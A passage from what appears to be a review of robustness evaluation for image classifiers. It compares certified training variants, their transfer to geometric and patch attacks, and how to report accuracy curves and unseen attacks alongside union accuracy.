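Jiang and colleagues go further and call norm robustness "the bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. They tested whether CURE, their certified training framework, also gives guarantees against changes it wasn't trained on. CURE-Joint sums the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses, CURE-Max uses the larger one, and CURE-Random applies each to half of the batch. The geometric tests use three combinations of rotation, shear, scaling, contrast and brightness changes. The patch tests let an attacker replace a 2 × 2 pixel square. All the figures are certified accuracies.

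| Training | Geometric mean score, CIFAR-10 | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Patch, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 28.1% | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| ℓ2 only | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Joint | 34.9% | 0.2% | 68.5% |
| CURE-Max | 32.0% | 0.1% | 65.8% |
| CURE-Random | 34.1% | 16.0% | 72.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 32.9% | 10.1% | 77.4% |

The geometric score is the ordinary average of the three tests. All four CURE versions beat ℓ∞ training on it, by 3.9 to 6.8 points. The paper names CURE-Scratch as the best, but CURE-Joint has the highest score in the paper's own figures, even though CURE-Scratch has the higher certified union accuracy. On MNIST, the largest geometric gain over ℓ∞ training was 0.6 points. Two CURE versions gained almost nothing against patches on CIFAR-10 and did worse than ℓ∞ training on MNIST. Training on two norms can therefore help against other changes, but a higher union accuracy doesn't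 reliably predict how much.

Robustness carries over less well from geometric changes to norm-bounded ones. At budgets of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, three networks trained for geometric guarantees had certified union accuracies of 1.6% to 21.5%, against 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. The table gives all three networks the same ℓ2 accuracy and the same ℓ1 accuracy, which is unlikely for separately trained networks and may be a copying error. If the networks do resist geometric changes, the result also counts against the bedrock claim, because they have little norm robustness.

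Wang, Wei and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in 2026. They took an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack at a time, and measured how its robustness to the other attacks changed. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, such as fog and blur. Training on most semantic attacks reduced norm robustness. This may be partly because the starting network was already robust to norm attacks and could lose some of that robustness.

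Overall, the evidence supports keeping norm tests as a minimum requirement, but not using them to predict accuracy under warps, patches or weather.

### Adding one curve and one unseen attack

A curve for one norm is enough to reveal most of what a single budget hides:

1. Choose the norm with the lowest accuracy, because it limits the union.
2. Take 1,000 test images and run a minimum-norm attack on both the new defence and one established baseline.
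3. If only a fixed-budget attack is available, run it at half the usual budget, the usual budget and twice that. An image lost at one budget stays lost at every larger one, so only the survivors need another attack.
4. Extend the curve until accuracy is close to zero. If it stays high at budgets that would ruin the picture, the attack is probably too weak.

Dong and colleagues' results include an example of such a weak attack. They tested a defence that adds random noise. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs gave a median smallest ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.293, more than a quarter of the pixel range, while a gradient-based attack gave 0.018.

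An elastic warp is a good choice for the unseen attack because it was among the hardest in MultiRobustBench. Kang and colleagues published code, six attack sizes and the reference accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, so the score takes six evaluations and no extra training. On 1,000 images, that means 6,000 attacks, fewer than the 10,000 needed to attack every CIFAR-10 test image once.

The researcher must not use the attack in training or to choose settings, and should test the baseline in the same way. The researcher should report the accuracy at each size as well as the score, and state whether the attack was targeted, meaning that it had to produce one particular wrong label. Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those from attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

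### Why the union should not include everything

Adding more attacks to the union makes it more likely to include one that defeats almost every network. Union accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under that attack, so it then hardly distinguishes between defences, as Dai and colleagues warned.

Suppose defence A has a union accuracy of 45% over three norms and defence B has 40%, but they score 3% and 4% under a strong elastic attack. Including that attack lowers their union accuracies to at most 3% and 4%. The union figure then no longer shows A's five-point lead on the norms, and B may rank first because of a one-point difference under the elastic attack. A milder attack can have the same effect if its budget is increased.

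Union accuracy over the usual norms should therefore keep its own column, with accuracy under the unseen attack next to it. If the classifier will face both kinds of attack, the paper can add a second union accuracy that covers both, and list every attack and size included. The separate columns are still needed to show which attack lowers the combined figure.
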